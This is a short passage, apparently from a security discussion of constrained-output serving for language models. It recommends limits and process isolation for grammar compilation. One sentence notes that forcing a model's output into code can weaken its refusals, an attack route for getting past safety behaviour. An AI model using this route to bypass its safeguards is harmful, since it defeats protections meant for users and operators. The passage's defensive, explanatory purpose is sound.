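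An attacker who controls the output format may have another advantage, since research from 2026 found that forcing a model's output into code can weaken its refusals.

Operators can reduce the risk to the server by limiting grammar size, compilation time and the memory used to store grammars. They can also compile each grammar in a separate process, so that a crash ends one request and leaves the server running.
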